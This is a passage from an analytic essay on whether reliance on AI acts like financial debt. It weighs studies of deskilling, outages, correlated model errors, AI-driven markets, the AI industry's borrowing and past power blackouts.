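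Other explanations are less comforting. The experienced Norwegians did no better with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it, in which case taking it away would make no difference. The Norwegian measure leaves out growths under 5 millimetres, and the Polish doctors may have been missing mainly small ones. With six experienced doctors, the result is also compatible with anything from a fall to about 23% to a rise to about 31%. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection held steady after AI arrived, but doctors may improve with practice over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

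### Learning something new with AI at hand

The evidence on people who never acquire a skill is stronger, because researchers can assign AI at random and give everyone the same test. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran such a trial at Anthropic with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and were told to work as fast as they could. Half could ask an AI assistant for help, including the complete solution. Then everyone took a quiz without AI.

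The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 marks out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster, although four people without AI ran out of time on the second task and nobody with AI did. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The group without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned.

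These people were new to the library, but more than half had been programming for at least seven years. What they learned depended heavily on how they used the AI. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns of use.

| What they did with the AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
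| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it fix or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The twelve people in the last three rows averaged 69%, slightly more than the group without AI, and the twelve in the first three averaged 33%. These groups are small, and people chose their own way of working, so some of the high scorers might have learned the library well anyway. Still, access to AI did not by itself stop people from learning.

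*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a larger experiment by Bastani and colleagues, with about 1,000 secondary school students. Those who could use GPT-4 freely did 48% better in maths practice but 17% worse in a later exam without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of the tool that guided students towards the answer did less harm.

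Liu and colleagues removed the AI after about ten minutes in their trials. In the first trial, people solved twelve fraction problems, and some of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more problems. Those who had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

The screening in that trial was flawed because Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and a person with GPT-5 could pass this test without knowing any fractions. They excluded 26% of the people without AI and 3% of those with it. In their second trial, with 585 people in the final sample, they screened everyone beforehand without AI. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6 (71% for people who had used AI against 77% for those who hadn't), and the difference in skipped problems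 was no longer statistically significant. Most of the harm was among the 61% who said they used the AI mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints did about as well as those without AI.

Ten minutes is too short for the AI users to have forgotten how to subtract fractions. But the people without AI had just worked through eleven problems, seeing the correct solution whenever they got one wrong, and the AI users had missed that practice. Some AI users may also have resented doing by hand what the AI had been doing for them, and their pay didn't depend on getting the answers right. The experiment shows that relying on AI can make people do worse in the next few minutes without it, but it can't show what months of reliance do.

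Some studies cover longer periods but don't assign AI use at random. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, unless they belonged to teams in the leading student programming competitions, which don't allow AI. One explanation is that those competitions admit only people who have learned to program, however they used AI along the way. Meng's proposed compulsory exams without AI may likewise identify the people who kept practising without leading anyone else to practise.

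### What organisations stop keeping

These experiments measure individuals, so none tests whether an organisation could cope without AI. But a rough calculation shows how much that depends on the number of staff.

Suppose AI multiplies each worker's output by g, and the firm uses up the whole gain by cutting staff or taking on more work. If the AI goes away, the remaining staff can do only 1/g of the work. If their unaided output has also fallen to a fraction h of its former level, they can do only h/g. The table applies this to productivity gains that Shen and Tamkin cite from earlier research. The last column uses h ≈ 0.79, based on the Polish clinics, where unassisted detection fell by about 21% of its former level.

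| Gain from AI | Fallback capacity if skills hold | If unaided output falls by 21% |
|---|---|---|
| Call-centre workers resolve 15% more issues | 87% | 69% |
| Software developers get 26% more done | 79% | 63% |
| Programmers finish a task 55.5% faster (g of about 2.25) | 44% | 35% |

Missing a growth isn't the same as working slowly, so the last column is only an illustration. Firms also rarely cut staff as far as a productivity gain would allow, and people can work overtime for a week. But the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figures. Fading skill does more damage than the smaller workforce when AI adds 15% to output, but the smaller workforce does most of the damage when AI more than doubles it. So as AI improves, losing people matters more compared with losing skill, even though the debate is mostly about skill.

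Unlike staff, a written procedure costs almost nothing to keep, but it goes out of date if nobody uses it. A firm that replaced its translation agency with AI can go back to the agency, unless so many other customers left at the same time that it closed. If the firm has a second AI supplier, losing the first might disrupt its work for only an afternoon. A second supplier protects against one company's outage or bankruptcy, but less well against errors that both systems make.

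### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban late that month, creating a natural experiment. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared the activity of more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain during the four working days before the ban began and the first four after.

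Experienced Italian programmers showed no systematic change in overall output, and only small falls in routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced ones became about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days, but the effect then shrank. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported that output fell by around 50% in those two days. Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that version, so its figure is not good evidence of dependence.

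The gain among less experienced programmers could easily have come from avoiding ChatGPT's errors, which were common in 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which it answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly, and users overlooked its errors 39% of the time.

We can learn little from the ban about losing AI today. ChatGPT had been available for only about four months, which is hardly enough time for skills to fade or for firms to reorganise around it. The study recorded only whether a programmer did any work of a given kind that day, so someone who did half the usual amount would often look unaffected. *Beyond Code* (2025) notes that the study covers only the immediate aftermath.

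Italian programmers still had other AI tools during the ChatGPT ban. GitHub Copilot, which also writes code, kept working, as did Claude and Google's Bard. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found tentative signs that Italians used more virtual private networks and encrypted routing, which let them get around the block. The activity data can't show how many programmers went back to their old methods and how many switched tools. Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping people from using AI in their pilot studies. On one recruitment platform, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and around a quarter still did so after stricter instructions.

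The outages of ChatGPT and Claude in 2025 and 2026 should be more informative, since many more people now depend on these tools. But measurements of output during them are hard to find, so it is unclear how much output falls and for how long. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) is a diary study of knowledge workers who went without their language models. Diaries can record whether people waited, worked by hand or opened a rival chatbot. To show how much work was lost, researchers would also need to compare the participants with similar people who still had AI.

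Even good figures on output during outages would need careful interpretation. If a tool fails for three hours and people make up the work that evening, hourly output drops sharply during the outage but daily output barely changes. This shows that the work could wait, but it may show nothing about whether people could have done it without the tool.

### When losing a skill is worth it

Someone could accept all this evidence of lost skill and still argue that the loss doesn't matter. Most people who use a calculator have become worse at long division and are better off. If the AI is dependable and improves the work, doing worse without it is an acceptable tradeoff.

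If we take the Polish result at face value and assume AI adds 8.1 percentage points to whatever doctors find alone, as in the randomised trials, a doctor whose unaided rate has dropped from 28.4% to 22.4% finds adenomas in 30.5% of patients with the AI on. The doctor's average detection rate is then higher than the old 28.4% as long as the AI is on for more than about 74% of colonoscopies. If it is on for 99% of them, the average is 30.4%, and the loss of skill is a minor harm.

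In the Polish clinics, the detection rate was only 2.9 points higher with AI than without it, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Even if the AI were always available, that gain would not make up for the six-point loss in unaided detection. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre took the paper to mean that AI still spots more cancers overall, and asked who would care about lost skill in that case. Doctors in the study did find more adenomas with AI than without it in the same months, but fewer than they had found before any of them used AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI because their comparison groups included doctors whose unaided work had already suffered.

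The calculator comparison also works only if the tool's errors are rare or obvious. A clerk who can't do long division can still notice that a total is a hundred times too big. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the participants who used AI fell behind most on finding errors, which people who supervise AI-written code have to do. As long as the AI makes mistakes that matter, losing the ability to recognise them is risky, even if losing the ability to do the work from scratch is fine.

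The other reply is that AI can teach. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies, though the study was retrospective and included only six doctors. The less experienced Norwegians improved while they had AI, but after it was removed their adjusted results were no better than before they had it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled five randomised trials and found that AI helps trainees while they are using it. It does not establish whether they become better doctors without AI, and identifies this question as the priority for future research.

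Whether people learn from AI seems to depend on how they use it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a game scored in discs, first with AI help and then without it. Once they played alone, those who had received help did no better overall than those who hadn't. But people who had explained their thinking to the AI in at least 40% of their messages averaged 1.78 more discs per game than players who had never had help. These people may simply have been more motivated, but the result fits those for programmers who asked about concepts and fraction solvers who asked for hints.

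But asking for answers is easier, and most people have work to finish. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, found that people asked the AI for help more often when doing so cost them less, and that those who asked did worse once it was taken away. An employer who wants AI to teach its staff would have to pay for the extra time, just as it would for time spent on checks.

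### Whether the loss behaves like a debt

Lost fallback capacity would resemble a debt if people didn't notice it, if it grew by itself, and if it came due at the worst possible time. The studies support these three conditions to very different degrees.

People only sometimes notice the loss. In the disc game, after playing without AI, players who had previously had its help rated their own success higher than the other players rated theirs, although they hadn't done reliably better. Among the AI users, the better someone did with help, the worse they tended to do alone. But Shen and Tamkin's programmers seem to have noticed, since those with AI correctly reported learning less than those without it. Organisations may find the loss harder to notice than individuals do. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that the data now collected on AI adoption mostly show people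 using skills they already have, and rarely show whether anyone is gaining new ones. A firm can see from its records that a junior programmer delivered ten features this month, but unless it tests the programmer, it can't tell that they couldn't manage without the AI.

There is little evidence that the loss grows, and none here that it compounds as the debt does in Meng's model. Most of the experiments lasted under an hour. The Polish study has only one period after AI arrived, so it can't show a trend, and in Norway there was no loss. The Codeforces records come closest to showing a growing loss, since users who learn more slowly fall further each year behind where they would have been. But they are still learning, so after three years of slow improvement they can cope with a failure better than they could at the start. Step 4 requires them to cope worse.

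A profession is different because its skilled people retire. Suppose newcomers who learn with AI end up three-quarters as able without it as their predecessors, roughly the ratio of the quiz scores in Shen and Tamkin's trial, and one worker in thirty leaves each year. Average unaided ability drops to about 92% of its old level after ten years and 75% after thirty. Going from a one-hour quiz to a career is a large leap, so these figures only give a sense of the pace. The loss would be slow, leaving plenty of time to notice it, but reversing it through new recruits would take just as long.

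The timing of the AI's removal is the least tested factor. In each study, someone outside the work chose when the AI went away. The Polish clinics followed a calendar, the experimenters followed a script, and the Italian authority acted on a privacy complaint. None of the studies shows how a clinic would manage if it lost its AI in its busiest week, or on the same morning as every other clinic nearby.

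## How dependence on AI differs from financial leverage

Critics argue that dependence on AI lacks the features that make debt dangerous. A bank that has borrowed heavily can lose far more than its initial loss, and can drag down other banks that made no mistake. A clinic that loses its AI on a busy morning does less work until the AI comes back. In steps 4 and 5 of the AI argument, the clinic is like the bank because reliance is supposed to make each failure more harmful and spread the harm to many users at once.

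### How borrowing multiplies a loss

A bank that buys assets of 100 with 95 of borrowed money and 5 of its own capital has a leverage of 20 (100 divided by 5). If it loses 3% of its assets on bad loans, they fall to 97 but it still owes 95. Its capital therefore falls by 60%, from 5 to 2, and its leverage rises to 48.5.

Suppose the bank's lenders or its regulator won't accept leverage above 20. With capital of 2, the bank can hold assets of only 40, so it has to sell 57 of them and use the money to repay debt. The sale is 19 times the original loss. In general, a bank that must return to a leverage of L has to sell L − 1 times whatever it loses, unless it can raise new capital.

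Selling 57 in a hurry may push prices down. If prices fall by 1%, a second bank that started with the same assets and debts but has no bad loans is left with assets of 99 and capital of 4. Its leverage is now 24.75, so it has to sell 19. That lowers prices again for everyone who holds the same assets.

The total loss depends on how much prices react to sales. Let f be the value that banks as a group lose for each unit they sell. A first loss forces sales 19 times as large, which cause a further loss of 19f times the first, and so on. The total is the first loss divided by 1 − 19f. If f is 0.02, a loss of 3 grows to 4.84, which wipes out nearly all of the group's capital of 5. If f is above about 0.053, each round of losses is bigger than the one before, and the banks fail. Regulators worry about this loop. City AM's *Bank of England sounds alarm on leveraged hedge fund bond bets* (2025) quotes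 a committee of the Bank warning of "a feedback loop of further forced selling".

### The same sums for an AI outage

Now suppose AI produces 40% of a firm's output, and people and other tools could do half of that work if the AI went away. The firm's fallback capacity is 50%. If the AI is down for three days, the firm loses 20% of its output on those days, or about 0.16% of a year's output.

Step 4 still holds for this firm. If its fallback capacity had been 80% before a quiet period, the same outage would have caused a loss of 0.07%, and if it loses all its fallback capacity, the loss will be 0.33%. But the loss rises linearly as fallback capacity falls, and it can't exceed 0.33% for this outage, because losing an AI that does 40% of the work can't reduce output by more than 40%. The bank's losses, by contrast, stop only when its capital is gone.

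A firm that relies on AI has no lender who can demand money because the AI is down. Nobody forces it to sell assets, and its trouble doesn't reduce the value of its competitors' assets. Competitors may even gain customers. Meng's model has a Ponzi zone for people with too much cognitive debt, but entering it doesn't trigger a demand for repayment. So the objection is that dependence passes a loss on to the user without multiplying it.

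This seems right for ordinary outages but is less clear for wrong output, because the 0.33% ceiling assumes that the worst an AI can do is stop working. An AI that recommends the wrong drug dose can do harm worth thousands of times the price of the task. That harm would be just as great in a hospital that started using AI yesterday. Dependence adds to it only if long-standing users take longer than new ones to notice the error or repair the damage. This is plausible, since programmers who learned with AI did so badly at finding errors, but it is a much weaker effect than a leverage of 20.

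A thin profit margin can also multiply a loss. If the firm keeps 5% of its revenue as profit and its costs don't fall during the outage, losing 0.16% of its annual revenue cuts its annual profit by 3.3%. Economists call this operating leverage. It would also magnify the owners' losses from a flood or a strike, and the loss from an AI outage stops growing when the AI comes back.

### Promises that assume the AI works

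A firm can take on something closer to debt by promising more work than it could deliver without AI. A translation agency that can do 100 pages a day by hand might use AI to do 200 and sell all 200 in advance. Its promises have due dates, as loans do. When the AI fails, the agency still owes 200 pages a day but can produce only 100, and its customers may claim damages.

Bauer (2026), who runs a compliance consultancy, gives a reason in *Three Ceilings* to expect more promises of this kind from lawyers, consultants and other experts. A careful legal memo used to be a sign of competence because it was expensive to produce. AI makes such documents cheap, so a competent firm has to show its competence in another way, such as by promising to pay if its work is wrong.

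The payment has to exceed the client's loss, because the client won't be able to prove every failure. If the client stands to lose 100,000 and could prove 85% of failures, the firm has to promise about 118,000. Bauer's main worry is that a checker who uses the same AI as the firm will miss the same errors. If that removes 40% of the failures the client could have proved, the client can prove only 51%, and the firm has to promise about 196,000.

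Courts limit such promises. Bauer estimates that US courts will enforce damages fixed in advance only up to roughly the actual loss, while for England he uses three times the loss as a central figure. The table applies these limits to the firm with the three-day outage, assuming its customers lose as much as the missing work was worth.

| Fallback capacity | Share of annual profit lost, no damages | With damages equal to the customers' loss | With damages of three times the loss |
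|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.3% | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 3.3% | 6.6% | 13.2% |
| 0% | 6.6% | 13.2% | 26.3% |

Promises can therefore double or quadruple the cost of an outage, even though the AI argument implies that this cost should shrink. A longer outage could bankrupt a firm with little capital, particularly if it has no insurance. Insurers began to exclude generative AI from some policies in January 2026. Bauer examined 24 combinations of service and country, and found that the exclusions raise the number of cases where the provider's capital, rather than the law, limits what it can promise from three to eleven. He chose the inputs by judgement, so the direction matters more than the numbers.

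A bank's lenders can refuse to renew their loans because of a rumour, and their refusal can make the rumour true. A firm that relies on AI also has obligations to its clients, but even if the firm is uninsured, panic doesn't make those obligations fall due early. A client who is due a report in March can't demand it in February out of fear that the AI will fail.

Bauer also models how a firm might let its fallback capacity decline. Staff learn only when they correct an AI failure, and they forget a little with every job they don't review. As failures become rarer, the firm has to review a larger share of its jobs to maintain its skills. If the learning term is ten times as strong as the forgetting term, the firm has to review half its jobs when the AI fails one time in ten, and 91% when it fails one time in a hundred. At some point many firms would find this too expensive and stop trying.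 The assumption that people learn only from failures is too strong, though, since a junior lawyer can learn a lot from reading a sound contract.

### Systemic risk without borrowing

Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) would accept that dependence isn't leverage and still reject the critic's conclusion, because leverage is only one of the five sources of systemic risk they list. The others are short-term promises to pay that are backed by assets nobody can sell quickly, exposure of many institutions to the same risk, chains of contracts between institutions, and a lack of substitutes for an essential service. They wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen's paper has the same title) for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors threats to the whole financial system.

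They then ask how AI could contribute to each source. They argue that if people came to rely on AI so completely that they could no longer do the tasks themselves, this would contribute to four of the five, all except leverage. They mark only whether a link exists, not how strong it is. They also conclude that financial regulators' existing tools would mostly be adequate, with some adjustments. So their report identifies several ways that reliance on AI could lead to a crisis, but provides no evidence of how likely any of them is.

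The lack of substitutes bears most directly on step 5. Suppose the firm with 50% fallback capacity gets half of that from its own staff and half from temporary workers and a second AI supplier. If it is the only firm to lose its AI, it can buy all the help it needs. If thousands of firms lose theirs on the same day and each gets only a tenth of the outside help it wants, fallback capacity drops to 27.5% and the outage costs 0.24% of a year's output instead of 0.16%. A common-mode failure is therefore worse for each firm than one that hits a single firm. But the cost can't exceed 0.25%, however many firms need outside help, because the firm still has its own staff.

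A shortage can also hurt people who never used the system that failed. Cecchetti and colleagues cite an estimate from October 2025 that ChatGPT had over 60% of subscriptions to generative AI services. Suppose a supplier with 60% of all demand fails, and a rival with 20% has been running at 70% of its capacity. The rival can serve about 29% of total demand but now receives 80%, so only about 36% of requests get through, and its existing customers lose service too. This is the closest an AI outage comes to a forced sale, because one group's emergency makes things worse for another. But the rival can protect its existing customers by serving them first, whereas a bank can't protect its assets from a fall in market prices.

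The 60% figure is a rough guide to dependence, because many people subscribe to more than one service and a subscription is weak evidence of how much work someone does with it. Cecchetti and colleagues argue that changing supplier would be costly, but they don't measure how long it takes or how much spare capacity rivals have. They illustrate the lack of substitutes with the faulty CrowdStrike software update of July 2024. More than two years later, the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) still refers to "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" without putting a number on it. The small number of firms that use AI also limits the damage. In 2024, 13% of EU companies outside finance used it, up from 8% the year before, with shares below 4% in Greece and above 25% in Denmark.

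The most interesting route to a sudden crisis resembles a bank run. Depositors normally don't examine their bank because they assume their money is safe, so bad news can alarm them all on the same day. People who have stopped checking AI output are in a similar position. If someone discovers a serious flaw in a widely used model, users may begin to doubt every answer it has given them. They would then all need substitutes at once, even though the AI was still running. In this account, complacency leads to a sudden crisis without any debt.

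It is unclear how strong the effect would be. Cecchetti and colleagues cite research showing that people abandon algorithms quickly after seeing them make mistakes, but lawyers kept using chatbots after the first scandal over invented cases. Depositors also have a reason to hurry that AI users lack. The last depositor in line may find the bank empty, while the last person to stop trusting a chatbot is worse off than those who stopped sooner only in having to wait longer for a substitute.

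### Whether different models make the same mistakes

If AI models from different suppliers make the same mistakes, a second supplier gives little protection against wrong answers, and a common-mode failure could happen even in a market with many suppliers.

Shared errors change the timing of losses more than their average. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a serious AI error in any month. If the errors are independent, about ten firms suffer one each month, and hardly ever more than 20. If the errors are fully shared, nothing happens in 99 months out of 100, and in the remaining month all 1,000 firms are hit together. The average is ten a month in both cases. But when errors are shared, quiet periods last longer, with no regular accidents at other firms to keep users alert, and when a failure does come, all the firms need help at once.

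*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models share errors, using 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and 71 models' answers on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random guessing among the wrong options would have given 13% and 33%.

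Models from the same company made the same errors more often than models from different companies, by 6.6 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2.2 on the smaller. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Accuracy mattered more than the company on the smaller leaderboard but less on the larger one. So buying from two companies helps somewhat, but perhaps less as models improve.

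Random guessing is a low standard, since some wrong answers are tempting to anyone. To correct for this, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten sets of questions and used the other models' choices to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means the most agreement possible, pairs of models scored between about 0.09 and 0.17, a modest excess. But the correction removes errors that most models tend to make, and those are the errors that would affect most users at once. The uncorrected figures are therefore probably closer to what matters for step 5.

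Tieman and Markou also found a possible way to choose a backup. They measured how similar two models' texts were by compressing them together, since a compression program saves more space when it finds the same patterns in both. The least similar pairs had about half the excess shared errors of the most similar pairs. Differences in the texts' meaning did not predict shared errors. Nobody has yet shown that a firm that chose its second supplier this way would fail less often.

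Law is a useful test because readers often can't spot a mistake in a legal answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority would be right more than 99% of the time. Weaker models may have lowered the majority's score, but shared errors must explain much of the gap.

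Models can also have high confidence in their shared mistakes. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), four models from OpenAI and Anthropic all gave wrong answers to six of 46 difficult science questions, and the errors that GPT-4.1 and the Claude models had in common were mostly confident. The sample is tiny, but it shows that asking a second chatbot to confirm the first one's answer can fail in some of the cases where a check is needed. Comparing models works better for catching invented references, because the models invent different ones.

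Exam questions are a stand-in for work, so Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring. Twenty firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants, and each interviewed its top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Part of the difference is not due to the models, since all the firms were filling the same job and some applicants were presumably unsuited to it. Kim and colleagues also cite an argument that similar rankings can help applicants on average, because those who get offers get more of them and can choose.

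### AI traders and market prices

In a financial market, one firm's mistake can make the next firm's mistake larger because everyone trades at the same prices, but this doesn't happen in these examples.

In Meng and Chen's model, the mistaken signal that AI users share doesn't average out however many investors there are, so prices fluctuate more. But on its own, a shared mistake moves the price by a certain amount and no further. Meng and Chen show that it multiplies losses only if the wrong price changes the asset's real value. For example, a company whose shares fall may have to pay more to borrow, which makes it worth less, which justifies a lower share price.

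They multiply extreme losses by 1/(1 − r), the same form as the forced-sale calculation, with r in place of 19f. (This r is unrelated to the interest rate in Meng's later model.) It is defined as

r = φρβ/λ′

Here φ is the share of investors using AI, ρ is how alike their signals are, β is how strongly prices feed back into real values, and λ′ is price impact, or how much a trade moves the price. Without feedback, β is zero, so r is zero and the multiplier is 1. This result follows from the definition of r, so it clarifies the argument but doesn't test it. Meng and Chen accept that other mechanisms, such as borrowing limits, can also amplify losses.

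From share holdings and prices, Meng and Chen estimate that r lies between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make extreme losses 18% to 54% larger. I would not put much weight on that range, because the feedback β comes from how slowly gaps between price and value close, and λ′ is hard to interpret. In the model, price impact falls as more investors use AI. Lower price impact normally means a deeper market, where trades disturb prices less. But the formula divides by λ′, so the feedback gets stronger instead, and Meng and Chen describe the market as becoming thinner.

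They also looked for evidence that would distinguish their mechanism from debt. Funds that have borrowed sell at different speeds when they run into trouble, so their returns should spread apart. The returns of investors who share an AI's errors should stay close together. The spread of returns among AI users was 1.08 times as large in stressful quarters as in calm ones, compared with 1.41 times among other investors. This fits their account, but the data are quarterly and include few crises, and they inferred who was using AI.

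The model also includes a calm before a crisis. When most investors use similar AI, prices are steadier than usual on most days and more volatile on the worst days. Prices move partly because AI users trade on their predictions, so the predictions look more accurate than they are, which encourages managers to rely on them more. Reliance therefore helps produce the calm, whereas in the six-step argument the calm comes first.

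Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, put language models into a simulated market. They first gave seven models 64 trading situations and removed the part of each response that the gap between price and value explained. What remained was more similar among more capable models, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. This evidence is weaker than the 21 pairs they compared would suggest, because the pairs come from only seven models. They estimate that about half of the variation in one model's remaining behaviour would persist however many models were averaged.

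Ross and colleagues then replaced random traders with AI ones, and prices followed the asset's true value more closely as the share of AI traders rose. So correlated behaviour did no harm when the traders had good information. They then gave every AI trader the same eight comments in each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. With only AI traders in the market, prices strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as in the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time.

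Nobody in this simulated market has borrowed money, so a shared error spreads without forced sales. Real funds do borrow. If AI leads many of them into the same losing position, lenders can demand repayment, and the bank's arithmetic applies in full. The result would be a financial crisis triggered by AI, and it would depend on how much the funds had borrowed. It would not show that a hospital or a law firm is leveraged because it uses AI.

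### The debt behind AI, and how it could reach users

The companies that supply AI have ordinary financial debts. In late 2025 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) put possible spending on AI infrastructure at over $5 trillion in five years, based on industry estimates, with about half coming from outside investors, mostly as debt. The largest builders are the "hyperscalers", technology companies that run enormous data centres. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) gives the Bank's estimate that their AI-related bonds will exceed $305 billion in 2026, more than double the 2025 figure.

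Large technology companies have financial obligations beyond the debt on their balance sheets. Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) reports that seven of them had less than $1 trillion of such debt in the second quarter of 2026, but also over $2 trillion of guarantees and contract commitments and nearly $1 trillion of leases that had yet to begin. Some of the guarantees cover the resale value of AI chips. The guarantor pays nothing while chips hold their price but must pay if the price drops, which is likely to happen when AI companies are already short of money.

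In Minsky's terms, most hyperscalers may still be hedge borrowers. Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*, a Swedish report on the ECB's review, notes that most of them now spend more on AI infrastructure than their operations bring in. But a company can borrow to expand and still earn enough to pay the interest and principal on its debt. The weaker companies around them look more like speculative borrowers. iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk* cites a warning from the rating agency Moody's that some may struggle to refinance loans maturing between 2027 and 2029.

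Two features of this borrowing make it riskier. First, according to the ECB, as reported by Realtid, much of the debt lasts longer than the chips it pays for. If a company repays a ten-year loan in equal instalments but its chips are useful for only five years, it still owes half the money when it needs new ones. Second, some of the financing is circular. A chip maker or cloud company invests in a smaller AI firm, which spends the money on the investor's own chips or computing. The investor's sales rise although no customer has paid for any AI, so outsiders can't easily tell how much demand there is for AI.

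If an AI company's revenue disappoints, lenders could refuse to renew its loans, leaving it unable to pay for computing. Its cloud provider could then cut it off, and everyone who uses its model would lose it. Bankruptcy does not always cut users off. The chips and buildings are already there, and creditors will usually earn more by keeping a data centre running than by closing it, provided customers pay enough to cover electricity and staff. A service priced below its running costs is in more danger. Its users might face a steep price rise rather than a shutdown, and those who had lost the skill to work without it would probably have to pay.

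Trouble at one supplier can also spread to others through finance. Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* quotes the Bank of England's warning that stress at one firm can affect financing for similar projects. A customer who keeps two AI suppliers to guard against technical faults could find both short of money in the same year, even if their models make entirely different mistakes.

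Financial trouble at least tends to give more warning than an outage. Investors already demand a higher return on hyperscalers' bonds than on other companies' bonds with the same credit rating, especially long-term ones, and the gap has widened. A firm that depends on one of these suppliers can watch that gap and arrange a substitute before its competitors need one too.

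## Whether electricity, computing and aviation are good precedents

Step 6 of the AI argument is that after a failure people do not rebuild what they lost, so each quiet period starts from a weaker position. Electricity and computing seem to be counterexamples. Both began as conveniences, and now hardly any business can work without them. Both have failed badly many times, and each time society recovered and engineers changed something to make the same failure less likely.

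Critics can accept that people lost their old skills. Very few towns could go back to gas lamps, or banks to paper ledgers, so fallback capacity in the old sense is almost gone. But people built new protection, such as spare generators, reserve power lines and teams who know how to restart a grid. Step 6 can therefore be literally true, since nobody relearned the old way of working, while its conclusion is false. Aviation looks like an even better case for the critics, because flying became much safer as automation took over most of it.

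The objection depends on how these recoveries came about, and on whether they were ever in doubt.

### Two blackouts, 38 years apart

On 9 November 1965, a relay at a hydroelectric plant on the Canadian side of the Niagara River disconnected one of five power lines running north towards Toronto. The other four took on its load and disconnected within about two and a half seconds. The power then surged south and brought down the grid across most of the north-eastern United States. The Federal Power Commission (1965), the regulator that investigated, estimated that 30 million people lost power, some for a few minutes and others for more than half a day.

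The relay set off a very large failure, though engineers had added it to protect against small ones. It was a safety device meant to act if the main protection failed. The plant's operator had reviewed its backup protection after losing the plant's entire output to a fault in 1956.

Restarting was slow because big power stations need electricity to run their pumps and fans before the boilers can make steam. Few utilities had installed a separate supply for this, because they did not think it credible that their whole system would go dead just as they lost their connections to neighbouring utilities. This comes close to steps 1 to 3 of the AI argument, since good service made total failure seem impossible and few utilities paid for protection against it. The Commission also thought that service was generally very good, and that the disruption came from people's growing dependence on it.

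Some organisations had kept a fallback. Boston's transit system had its own generators and kept running. New York's electricity company, Consolidated Edison, followed a restoration plan it had written in 1938 and kept up to date. Even so, the last district of the city did not get power back until 6:58 the next morning.

A year later, *Anniversary of the Night* (Time, 1966) reported that the power companies had "belatedly" begun a huge effort to modernise their equipment and procedures. In 1968 the industry founded a council, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), to write reliability rules, which companies followed voluntarily.

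Another, larger blackout followed on 14 August 2003. Overloaded lines in Ohio sagged into untrimmed trees while the alarms that should have warned the operators malfunctioned, according to Colorado Country Life's *Challenges Remain 50 Years After the Great Northeast Blackout*. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) put the number of people affected at 50 million. Some waited four days for power. The blackout cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion, and Canada lost 18.9 million hours of work.

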